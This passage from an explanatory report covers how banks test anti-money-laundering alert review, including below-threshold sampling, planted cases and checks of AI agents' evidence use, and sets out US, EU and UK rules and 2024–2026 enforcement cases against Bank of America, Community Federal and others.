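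To test the earlier rule on repeated cash deposits of between $7,000 and $10,000, the tester lowers the first figure to $6,000, samples the customers who newly trigger the rule, and mixes them with ordinary alerts so that reviewers don't know which is which. If 6% of the ordinary alerts lead to a SAR but only 1% of the new ones do, the threshold is probably in a sensible place. If the rate is 6% for both, the rule is excluding activity that is just as suspicious as what it catches. For a model that raises alerts at a score of 70, the tester would sample customers who scored in the 60s.

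U.S. Bank did this kind of testing from 2007 to 2012, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). The bank had capped the number of alerts from its monitoring system, and staff investigated samples of the activity just below the cut-off. In November 2011 they concluded that, over the previous year, an average of 50% of the transactions they reviewed had led to a SAR. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the testing in April 2012. When it later reviewed part of the period, it filed more than 2,000 late SARs on transactions worth over $700 million.

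The bank also blocked new alerts on any account that had produced one in the previous 90 days, even if the earlier alert had led to a SAR. A limited review of three rules found that this had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that were worth investigating. A tester should therefore look for everything that can stop an alert from reaching an analyst, including caps, waiting periods and false hit lists.

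Even a well-chosen threshold is useless if the rule doesn't work. The HKMA rebuilt banks' rules from their written specifications and compared the resulting alerts with those from the live systems. Most rules worked as intended, but a test like this can reveal wrongly coded transactions or an incorrectly entered threshold.

None of these tests finds a scheme that no rule comes close to catching. The tester could investigate random customers who have never triggered an alert, but that is slow. In the earlier example of a bank with 100,000 customers, the rule missed 40 launderers, so investigators would have to examine about 2,500 customers to find one.

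### Planting cases with known answers

Planted cases measure how many errors reviewers catch, and may also keep them alert. To test the investigator on Tessaly's case, one could prepare two nearly identical files. In one, Dunmere surrendered its licence before it paid Tessaly, and in the other the licence was still valid when it paid. An investigator who reaches the same conclusion in both has probably not used the licence register.

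The tester needs innocent cases as well as suspicious ones, because otherwise someone who escalates everything would score perfectly. The outside evidence is harder to prepare, since nobody can plant an entry in a public register. The tester can give reviewers a saved copy of a record, though this shows them where to look, or use real companies whose records already contain the decisive fact.

A small set of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer catches errors. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 has caught 70%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

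Planted cases can also show whether an AI agent is using the evidence. Chaughule and colleagues gave language models the same case twice, once with a risk score of 0.10 and once with 0.90. When clear evidence contradicted the score, the small model in their system, Llama 3.1 8B, followed the wrong score 96% of the time, compared with 16% for the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Newer models may do better, but a bank can easily run the same test. If changing only the score changes the agent's conclusion, the agent isn't providing an independent check.

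Real cases that others have already solved also provide known answers to test against. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on tracing stolen or laundered cryptocurrency in 24 such cases. With GPT-6 Astra, an average of 81% of the transfers the agent reported were relevant, but it found only 60% of those it should have. In the Bybit case, 94% of the reported transfers were relevant, but the agent found less than 1% of those it should have found. A reviewer who checked only the reported transfers would not have discovered how many were missing.

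The answer key also needs checking. In another of the 24 cases, the agent saw but didn't report 193 relevant transfers, 192 of which were for an amount of zero. Leaving those out may be sensible, but they count as misses in the score.

Simulated cases avoid doubts about what happened. The software from Östman and colleagues generates accounts and payments in which every laundering transaction is labelled. It can also mislabel transactions on purpose, so a bank can measure how much labelling errors distort its results. But simulated customers have no court records or news coverage, so these cases test monitoring rather than open-source checking.

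### Running the system alongside analysts

Before relying on a new system, a bank can run it for a month on the same live alerts its analysts are deciding, without showing the analysts its conclusions or giving it theirs. An experienced reviewer then examines every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements, because the software and the analysts may have missed the same thing.

The Wolfsberg Group considers running old and new systems in parallel an outdated way of testing. It prefers to test a new monitoring model on past data, and argues that the model should find different risks instead of reproducing the old system's results. It still recommends reviewing good SARs that came from the old system and would have been missed by the new one.

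That argument is stronger for payment data, which stay the same, than for web searches, whose results change. An agent that investigates a 2023 alert in 2026 may seem better than the original analyst because it finds a conviction from 2025. It may also miss an article that has since disappeared. A live comparison avoids both problems and is worth the extra work when the bank wants to test how well an agent uses open sources.

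A comparison of a new system with the old one should track individual cases as well as totals. The money-mule system in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* produced 302 alerts in a month, compared with 211 under the rule-based reports. Those totals don't show how many mules the old reports found that the new system would have missed.

### Tracing claims back to their sources

Testers can miss bad evidence if they check only the final decision, so they should also draw a random sample of individual claims from finished files and check each one against its source. Even when nearly all claims are correct, many files can contain an error. If 98% of claims are correct and each file contains twelve, about 22% of files will have at least one wrong claim, assuming the errors are independent.

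Software can check whether a quotation appears in its source, but not reliably whether it is relevant. Chaughule and colleagues replaced the regulations in their test cases with others that didn't apply. Llama 3.1 8B, which judged each case several times, still raised 123 flags, and in 50 of them it quoted an irrelevant rule word for word. The system's automatic citation check accepted all of these quotations.

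Checking the claims in a file also doesn't reveal what the file left out. The tester should therefore list the sources each file ought to have used, such as the licence register for Dunmere, and count how often the agent or analyst searched them.

### Figures that mislead when read alone

Two banks each review 10,000 AI recommendations, and both report that their reviewers agreed with 98%.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
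|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 1,000 |
| Errors that reviewers corrected | 200 | 200 |
| Agreement with the software | 98% | 98% |
| Errors that reviewers approved | 0 | 800 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 50 | 50 | 10 |

Reviewers at two banks can agree with their software equally often even if one bank checks far less thoroughly. For example, Bank A might have excellent software and careful reviewers. Bank B's software might be wrong five times as often, but if its reviewers read only one file in five and approve the rest, they will find about as many errors as Bank A's reviewers do. Only a test with deliberately planted errors would show the difference.

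The override rate is the remaining 2% at both banks. If it falls, the software may have improved, or reviewers may have stopped checking its recommendations. A rise may mean that they are catching more errors or wrongly rejecting good recommendations. A second reviewer should examine a sample of the overrides to find out how many were right.

The number of alerts closed per hour measures speed, not accuracy, and may exclude alerts that analysts escalate. A manager who uses this figure to clear a backlog may also hide the cause of the backlog, which the HKMA notes can be a shortage of staff or badly designed rules.

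The share of alerts that lead to a SAR can rise while a bank catches less crime. Suppose 1,000 alerts lead to 100 SARs, a rate of 10%. If the bank then raises a threshold and gets 500 alerts and 80 SARs, the rate rises to 16%, but the bank files 20 fewer SARs. Analysts can also raise the rate by filing SARs on weak grounds. The rate is more useful alongside the results of below-threshold testing and a review of SAR quality.

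### What to do about a bad result

The bank should decide before the test what error rate it will accept. The people who built or use the system shouldn't decide whether it passed. CBUAE's *Post-Implementation Testing, Tuning, and Validation* (2021) calls for validators who have no stake in the result, though developers may do some of the work if an independent person reviews it critically.

| Result | Response |
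|---|---|
| One analyst misses planted errors that colleagues catch | Retrain the analyst and test again with new cases |
| Activity below the threshold is suspicious about as often as activity above it | Change the threshold and provide staff for the extra alerts |
| Auto-closures may exceed the accepted error rate, or an error could affect many alerts | Stop auto-closing those alerts until a new test shows that the problem is fixed |
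| The fault existed before the test | Review the past cases that it could have affected |

If most analysts miss the same planted error, retraining them one by one probably won't help. They may have too little time, or no access to the source that contains the answer.

The cause of an error can matter more than the number of errors. Suppose the bank accepts an error rate of up to 2% and finds one wrong auto-closure in a sample of 300, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 1.6%. The agent had written "no court cases found" because a software update in June stopped it from opening a court website. Although the sample result is within the bank's 2% threshold, the same fault could affect every closure since June that relied on that site.

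The bank should stop auto-closing those alerts at once. It can then use the agent's search records to find the files in which the website failed to load, and investigate those again. If the agent didn't keep such records, the bank will have to reopen every alert closed since June that depended on a court search. Supervisors can also order a review of past cases, as the OCC did in its *Consent Order* (2024) against Bank of America.

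## What regulators require and the gaps they have penalised

Banks in the United States and the European Union must notice, examine and report suspicious activity, but the law largely leaves the method to them. Neither jurisdiction has a general rule requiring an open-source search on every alert. The large penalties of 2026 mostly followed failures earlier in the process, when software or staff never passed the activity to an investigator.

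### What US examiners expect

Every US bank must have an anti-money-laundering program with internal controls, independent testing, a responsible officer, training and ongoing customer due diligence. FinCEN's order against Bank of America describes ongoing due diligence as understanding the nature and purpose of the customer relationship, monitoring for suspicious transactions and updating customer information where the risk warrants it. A bank that still monitors Tessaly against a 2023 profile may therefore have a compliance problem even if it investigates every alert well.

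The FFIEC manual adds what examiners look for in alert review. They expect enough trained staff, alert criteria that suit the bank's customers, and independent validation of the monitoring system. The manual isn't law, but regulators refer to it when they order a bank to improve. The OCC's 2024 order against Bank of America turned such expectations into specific duties. The bank must:

- give staff written standards for handling each type of alert
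- record how staff dealt with every alert, including those that began with an employee's referral or a police inquiry
- consider what it knows about the customer when it investigates
- keep enough documentation to support its conclusions
- provide effective investigative systems and tools, in proportion to the risk

These duties bind only Bank of America, but other banks can use them as a guide to what the OCC considers adequate. The list doesn't mention web searches, but a bank could include company registers and news archives among its investigative tools and would have to show that they suit its risks.

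In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC adopted standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. The OCC still imposed two large penalties for missed and late reports in October.

In April 2026, FinCEN also proposed changes to the program rules and withdrew its July 2024 proposal. BDO, an accounting and consulting firm, calls the changes a fundamental reform.

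### News searches and decisions not to file

FinCEN said in August 2020, answering banks' questions, that its due diligence rule doesn't categorically require them to search the media for every customer or beneficial owner, either when an account opens or later. Each bank decides how much information it needs based on the customer's risk.

In January 2021 FinCEN and the federal banking regulators said that finding negative news in a search doesn't automatically require a SAR. A bank may use the news to assess unusual transactions, but still has to decide whether the activity meets the legal standard for reporting. The article about Peter Novak's smuggling charge would therefore not require a report by itself, but cash deposits that fitted the alleged smuggling might.

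The same agencies published further answers on 9 October 2025, which they presented as a way to reduce the burden on banks and produce more useful reports, as Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End Developments in Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) explains. Three of the answers affect alert review directly:

- A bank doesn't have to document a decision not to file a SAR.
- Transactions at or near $10,000 don't require a SAR merely because of their size. The bank must have reason to suspect that the customer is evading the currency report.
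- After filing a SAR, a bank doesn't have to carry out a separate review of the account to see whether the activity has continued. It can rely on its normal risk-based monitoring.

Under the answer about transactions near $10,000, the restaurant owner's four deposits justify a closer look, but the amounts alone don't require the bank to report them.

A bank that chooses not to record closures can't trace the effects of a software fault or show an examiner why it closed an alert that later looks serious. Some banks don't have that choice. A 2024 order requires Bank of America to document each decision on whether to file a suspicious activity report, and the key facts behind each decision not to file.

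### Testing the software

The OCC's 2024 order also requires Bank of America to document how it chooses and adjusts its monitoring software's rules and thresholds, and to test them regularly. An independent party must periodically validate the data, models, rules and filters. The bank must also identify activity that the software doesn't cover and have people check it.

The validation report must describe to the board every instance in which a fault kept potentially suspicious activity from further review, how the bank corrected the fault, and the testing that showed the correction worked. If an agent had been missing court records since June, the report would have to describe that fault even if the overall error rate was acceptable.

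On validation, the order refers to 2011 guidance on model risk and a 2021 statement on how that guidance applies to anti-money-laundering systems. The 2011 guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the knowledge, independence and authority to get problems fixed. The 2021 statement clarified that the guidance doesn't have the force of law or set a fixed timetable for validation. Banks have to check for newer versions. For example, the OCC's 2026 order against Community Federal Savings Bank provides that any guidance it cites includes whatever later replaces it.

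A bank that buys an AI agent still has to meet these obligations. A vendor's figure of "up to 50%" less research time doesn't show an examiner how the bank validated the agent for its own customers.

### Automated decisions in the European Union

From 10 July 2027, Article 76 of the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation (Regulation 2024/1624) will allow banks to make decisions using automated processing or AI under three conditions.

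1. **Data:** The system may process only data that the bank obtained under the regulation's customer due diligence rules.
2. **Human intervention:** Certain decisions need "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate. They are decisions to start, refuse or continue a customer relationship, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, and to increase or reduce due diligence.
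3. **Explanation:** The customer can obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except where it concerns a suspicious transaction report.

Closing an alert isn't on the list of decisions that need human intervention, so a bank could argue that software may close a routine alert on its own if the data condition is met. The argument is weaker if the closure also lowers the customer's risk rating and leads to fewer checks, because reducing due diligence is on the list. The argument also doesn't protect a bank whose software closes an alert that the bank should have reported.

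The article doesn't define "meaningful". There is a good case that an investigator has intervened meaningfully if they open the cited pages, repeat a search and have the authority to reject the recommendation. The case is weaker for someone who approves 90 files a day after reading the summaries, though the bank's records may look the same. Results from tests with planted errors would help the bank show the difference.

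Until the new regulation applies, the main EU limit on fully automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation. With some exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can count as such a decision when a lender draws strongly on it. The case concerned loans, but the reasoning could matter to a bank that closes accounts because of a risk score and has staff approve the closures as a formality.

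The EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, puts extra duties, including record-keeping and human oversight, on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. The list doesn't include banks' monitoring for money laundering, so a system that only does this normally isn't high-risk. If the bank also used the system to decide who could borrow, it probably would be.

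The 2024 regulation is stricter about records than US guidance. It requires banks to assess transactions against any relevant facts they know or hold, and to keep a record of the information they considered and the result for five years, whether or not they file a report. An American bank could lawfully close Tessaly's alert without writing down its reasons, but from July 2027 a Spanish bank that had assessed the same payments for suspicion could not.

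### The UK and the international standard

Under the UK's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, bank staff can commit a crime by failing to report money laundering that they know about, suspect or have reasonable grounds to suspect. Because reasonable grounds are enough, an analyst who has read in an outside source that a customer's supplier doesn't exist can't avoid the duty to report by ignoring it.

The UK's Money Laundering Regulations 2017 require firms to scrutinise transactions and keep customer information up to date, but they don't require a news search for each alert. They forbid firms to rely solely on the register of people with significant control when checking who owns a company, so a Companies House entry is not enough for that check. For automated decisions, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 uses a test of meaningful human involvement, much as the EU's new regulation does.

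FATF's international standards require countries to make banks monitor transactions, report suspicions promptly and keep the results of their analysis for at least five years. They give little guidance on where to search, but they cite information from public databases and the internet as an example of what a bank might add to its checks on higher-risk customers. National law then determines what a bank must do.

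The table compares the US position with the EU rules that apply from July 2027.

| Outside check | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Compare customers with sanctions lists | Necessary in practice, because dealing with a listed person can be illegal | Required |
| Consult an ownership register for a new corporate customer | Not required; the bank asks the customer | Proof of registration or a register extract required |
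| Search the news for every customer | Optional, depending on risk | No blanket requirement |
| Search open sources to explain an alert | Expected where the facts and risk call for it | Expected where the facts and risk call for it |

The last row leaves analysts the most room for judgement. The US rule on SARs refers to "the available facts", and a dealer's licence that anyone can look up in two minutes more clearly counts as available than a paper court file in another country. For Tessaly, if nobody had checked the register, the bank would struggle to defend a closure that relied on Dunmere being an active car dealer.

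### Community Federal: software that closed the wrong alerts

Community Federal Savings Bank in Woodhaven, New York, provides banking services behind other companies' products, including Wise's US dollar accounts and Crypto.com's prepaid card. Its payment business had grown quickly since 2020. The bank signed a consent order with the OCC on 24 April 2026, and an OCC news release (2026) announced it on 21 May.

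The OCC found that the bank hadn't adjusted its alert criteria to suit its growing payment business. The bank used an automated triage system to decide which alerts people should see. The OCC found that this system "auto-closed a very high percentage of all ingested alerts", including some that needed further review, because of faults in its "logic, data, and methodology".

Banking Dive reported that the system had closed a very high percentage of the alerts that *should have been escalated*, but the order gives the percentage of all alerts. Suppose a system receives 10,000 alerts, of which 300 need escalation. If it closes 9,500, including 60 of the 300, it has closed 95% of all alerts but only 20% of those that needed escalation. If those 9,500 included 240 of the 300, the first figure would still be 95%, but the second would be 80%. The order doesn't provide the numbers needed to tell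 which example is closer to what happened.

Most alerts are false positives, so a high closure rate doesn't prove that a system is faulty. This system was deficient because it closed alerts it should have escalated. A bank defending its own system would therefore need to test a sample of its closed alerts rather than show a lower closure rate.

Besides the problems with the triage system, the OCC found that the bank didn't understand some of its customers' businesses or the purpose of certain payments. The bank's staffing was weak, and its internal auditor had missed weaknesses and failed to test high-risk areas effectively. The bank had also broken a rule requiring banks to search their records for suspects named by FinCEN.

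Community Federal neither admitted nor denied the findings, and the order didn't include a fine. The bank told American Banker that its repairs were "well underway" (*Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program*). The OCC credited the bank with having begun corrective work, according to Willkie's *OCC orders NY-based bank to improve AML compliance controls* (2026).

The bank's failures were in detection, automatic closure, knowledge of its customers, testing and staffing. The order doesn't describe the triage system as AI. It also doesn't accuse analysts of failing to search public sources, although such searches might have helped the bank understand its customers' businesses.

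The remedy resembles the blind re-review of closed alerts. An independent consultant must look for suspicious activity that the bank should have reported and check the quality of its earlier SARs. If the bank rejects the consultant's advice to file or correct a SAR, the consultant's report must list the case and the bank's reasons.

### Bank of America: alerts that never reached an investigator

In its December 2024 order against Bank of America, the OCC found a systemic failure to set appropriate thresholds for deciding when an alert should lead to a case investigation. It also found that the bank had not provided enough resources for investigations, had failed to meet its duty to file SARs, and had not corrected an earlier problem with customer due diligence (OCC, 2024).

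This kind of threshold applies to alerts the monitoring system has already generated. An alert below it doesn't become a case, so no investigator checks the customer's explanation or looks at a register. The threshold and staffing faults can hide each other, because a threshold that sends few cases to investigators makes a small team look sufficient. The order contains no claim, however, that the bank set its thresholds to suit the size of its team.

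Bank of America neither admitted nor denied those findings and paid no penalty at the time, according to Bloomberg Law's *BofA Reaches Anti-Money-Laundering Consent Agreement With OCC* (2024). On 13 October 2026, FinCEN assessed a $1.2 billion penalty against the bank and the OCC assessed one of $750 million. OFAC reached a separate $11.6 million settlement over apparent sanctions violations the same day.

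Together with the sanctions settlement, these penalties total about $1.21 billion, the figure the U.S. Treasury announced, not $1.96 billion. MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures* explains that FinCEN credited the OCC's $750 million towards its own $1.2 billion penalty, which leaves $450 million to pay for FinCEN's penalty. ABC News' *US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine* (2026), an Associated Press story, says the $750 million goes to the OCC, but the OCC's announcement states that the Treasury receives the money.

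The OCC's findings in 2026 went further than those in 2024. *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026), a news version of the regulator's announcement, reports that the bank's monitoring system had not properly monitored trillions of dollars in transactions. The bank had known for years that it wasn't escalating potentially suspicious activity to investigators, and it still wasn't doing so more than a year after agreeing to the 2024 order.

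The OCC also criticised failings that better alert thresholds alone wouldn't have fixed. Both the officer responsible for the program and the staff lacked sufficient skills, key employees hadn't been properly trained to investigate suspicious activity, and the audit team had missed long-standing problems.

In its settlement with FinCEN, Bank of America admitted the facts and violations in the order, which mostly cover January 2018 to July 2025. It admitted acting "willfully", but that doesn't mean it set out to help launderers. In these cases, the government has to show only reckless disregard or willful blindness, not that the bank knew it was breaking the law or had a bad motive.

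Bank of America failed to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time, according to *Treasury Penalizes Bank of America More Than $1.21 Billion* (2026). More than $1 billion of that involved priorities such as Chinese money laundering networks and fraud. These sums measure suspicious transactions, not proven criminal money. The settlement requires a third party to help the bank look for suspicious activity it missed.

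Akiva's *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties* reports two more of the Treasury's findings about the failures. The bank relied heavily on police inquiries and other banks' warnings to identify suspicious activity, instead of its own systems. It also responded slowly to concerns about customers who received money from unknown third parties. A payment such as Dunmere's $124,000 to Tessaly can raise the same concern, and an analyst doesn't need advanced software to ask who the payer is.

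Outside information can help an analyst interpret an alert, but it is a poor replacement for monitoring. The money may have left an account months before police ask about it.

In its 2024 findings, the OCC criticised thresholds, resources and reporting. It did not blame AI, and a person can set a bad threshold in a simple rule as easily as in a machine-learning system. Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* gives technology a larger role, presenting the case as a warning to banks that lack empowered investigators and proper oversight of their monitoring technology. That lesson is reasonable, but "overreliance" is the article's description.

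Bank of America said it had invested billions of dollars in technology, had thousands of employees working against financial crime, and was far along with the required repairs.

### Merrill Lynch: a score of 19

Merrill Lynch, Bank of America's brokerage business, agreed in June 2026 to pay $7.5 million to settle charges from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US brokers. From April 2020 to September 2024, Merrill left most of its anti-money-laundering work to Bank of America's company-wide program.

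InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* describes how software called Event Processor combined related alerts into groups and gave each group a risk score. Merrill investigated a group for a possible SAR only if it scored at least 20, regardless of what a search of public records might have revealed about the customer.

Suppose a broker has 10,000 groups of alerts, and 4,000 score below the cut-off of 20, so investigators don't see them. If 3% of those 4,000 would have led to a SAR, the broker misses 120 reports, even if investigators are right about every group they do see.

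On the known facts, this was a policy choice about a score, though some accounts call it a software flaw. The reports would have been missing even if the software had calculated every score as intended. Compliance Week similarly attributes the missing reports to gaps in the monitoring threshold. Merrill neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing.

The case also shows why a bank should act on its own tests. FinTech Global's *Why Merrill Lynch's $7.5m penalty should worry AML teams* notes that the SEC examined what the firm did after internal testing exposed weaknesses. The article advises firms to test activity that didn't generate alerts and to document every threshold change. This advice is commentary on the settlement, not a legal duty, but the testing it recommends is the kind U.S. Bank stopped in 2012 after finding too many suspicious transactions below its cut-off.

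### American Express and UBS: what the firm should have been looking at

Five days before the Bank of America penalties, the OCC fined American Express National Bank $350 million. The bank had failed to promptly identify, evaluate and adequately report about $13 billion of suspected trade-based money laundering over the past decade, according to *OCC Fines American Express National Bank $350 Million Over Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2026).

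Part of the problem was the bank's risk assessment, which concentrated on deposit accounts, a fairly small part of the business, and gave too little weight to credit and charge cards. The OCC also found that customer checks, independent testing and training were weak, and that resources were too few. This was mainly a failure of detection and staffing, and even perfect verification of alerts may have no effect on a product that the bank barely monitors.

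The UBS Financial Services case comes closest to a failure to use outside information. FinCEN imposed a $125 million penalty on the firm in August 2026. According to Miller & Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS*, FinCEN found that the firm knew, or should have known, about the higher risks of certain customers, but opened or kept their accounts without adequate controls or enough scrutiny of the warning signs.

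FinCEN also identified hundreds of suspicious transactions, worth tens of millions of dollars, that the firm hadn't reported accurately or on time. The customers had engaged, or were alleged to have engaged, in illicit conduct in Russia and Latin America. If those allegations were public, a news search could have found them. But the summary doesn't show where they appeared, and the firm may already have had the information. If it did and took too little action, that was a failure of judgement that another search wouldn't have fixed.

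In its criticism of the firm, FinCEN mentioned risk ratings and restrictions as possible controls. It did not demand that the firm close every risky account, which matters because banks have also got into trouble for closing accounts.

### When an automated filter freezes an innocent person's money

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several US states paid unemployment benefits on prepaid cards issued by Bank of America. Criminals stole some of the money, and cardholders reported transactions they hadn't made. The bank used an automated fraud filter to deny these claims and freeze accounts, and honest people lost access to benefits they depended on.

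In July 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces US consumer finance law, and the OCC fined the bank $225 million. According to Visbanking's *CFPB and OCC Fine BoA $225 Million*, the CFPB's share was $100 million, which leaves $125 million for the OCC. The bank also had to repay money that the filter had wrongly denied, compensate people for harm they suffered while their accounts were frozen, and offer a review to those who wanted more. The OCC has since ended its part of the case, according to a June report, *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* (Hill, 2026).

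This was a fraud filter, and the legal duties differ from those for money-laundering alerts. But as at Community Federal, software made a decision that an investigator should have made. Community Federal's system closed alerts that needed investigation, while this filter treated a warning sign as grounds to withhold money without an adequate investigation.

The harm also falls on different people. A wrongly closed laundering alert may leave no visible victim, while a frozen benefit card can mean that someone can't pay rent. If a filter wrongly flags 2% of 100,000 honest cardholders, the bank has 2,000 files to read if it sends the cases to investigators, but 2,000 people lose access to their money while they wait if it freezes the accounts at once. A bank can reduce the damage by limiting a temporary block to the disputed payment, reviewing it quickly, and giving the customer a way to reach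 a person.

### The dispute over closing accounts

Some customers and politicians accuse US banks of "debanking", or closing accounts because the bank dislikes the customer's politics, religion or lawful business. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against the practice. It told banking regulators to remove reputation risk (the danger that bad publicity about a customer will damage the bank) from the guidance they use to examine banks. The OCC had already told its examiners in March 2025 to stop assessing reputation risk.

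The dispute has since reached prosecutors. Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026) discusses the referral of certain account-closure decisions to the Attorney General. It also cites reports of subpoenas requiring banks to name the people whose accounts they had allegedly closed for such reasons and to explain the closures. A US Attorney's Office reportedly opened its investigations on its own initiative and is coordinating with the OCC. The government may argue that the banks broke laws including a 1989 act that allows civil penalties for certain frauds involving banks. The investigations are not findings of wrongdoing by the banks.

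A bank that closes an account after filing a SAR can't tell the customer about the report, which makes the closure hard to defend. A customer who gets no explanation may reasonably suspect a political motive, even if the bank had evidence of fraud. The same secrecy could also protect a bank that closed the account because of an embarrassing headline. The bank therefore needs to record its reason in the file, where an investigator with access can find it.

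The dispute doesn't prevent banks from using adverse media to investigate crime. FinCEN's 2021 answers still distinguish between reading news to understand a transaction and treating the news itself as grounds for a report. They also confirm that filing a SAR doesn't oblige a bank to close the account. However, it has become riskier to close an account because of adverse media that concerns reputation and has no link to the customer's financial conduct.

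| What the analyst finds | How it can support a decision |
|---|---|
| Prosecutors have charged the customer with a fraud that matches the payments | It supports a fuller investigation, with the charge described as a charge |
| A court convicted the customer of laundering money through a similar business | It may justify closer monitoring, restrictions or closure, depending on its age and the current activity |
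| Newspapers criticise the customer's lawful political campaign | It isn't evidence of financial crime |
| Activists object to the customer's lawful industry | The objection isn't evidence of financial crime, though the business may have specific laundering risks |

Real cases can mix these categories. An article may criticise a political group and also report that its treasurer stole donations. The analyst should record the alleged theft, check whether it concerns the customer, compare it with the account, and leave the group's opinions out of the reasoning. Screening software that gives the whole article one "negative" score doesn't separate the alleged theft from the political criticism. Even if the software scores negativity and risk separately, as Chernakov and colleagues' system does, a bank should be wary of letting the negativity score influence decisions to close accounts.

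FinCEN criticised UBS Financial Services for keeping risky accounts without enough justification, and prosecutors are asking other banks to justify closures. To help justify either decision, a bank should record the transactions that caused concern, the evidence about them, the explanations it tested, and the less drastic controls it considered.

"Close account due to negative news" would be a poor reason for closing Peter Novak's account, because prosecutors dropped the charge in January 2025. "Customer hasn't explained $80,000 in cash deposits, and his reported income doesn't account for them" would give a reviewer something to check. If Novak then produced a contract for the sale of a boat and the buyer confirmed it, the bank would have a reason to keep the account open.
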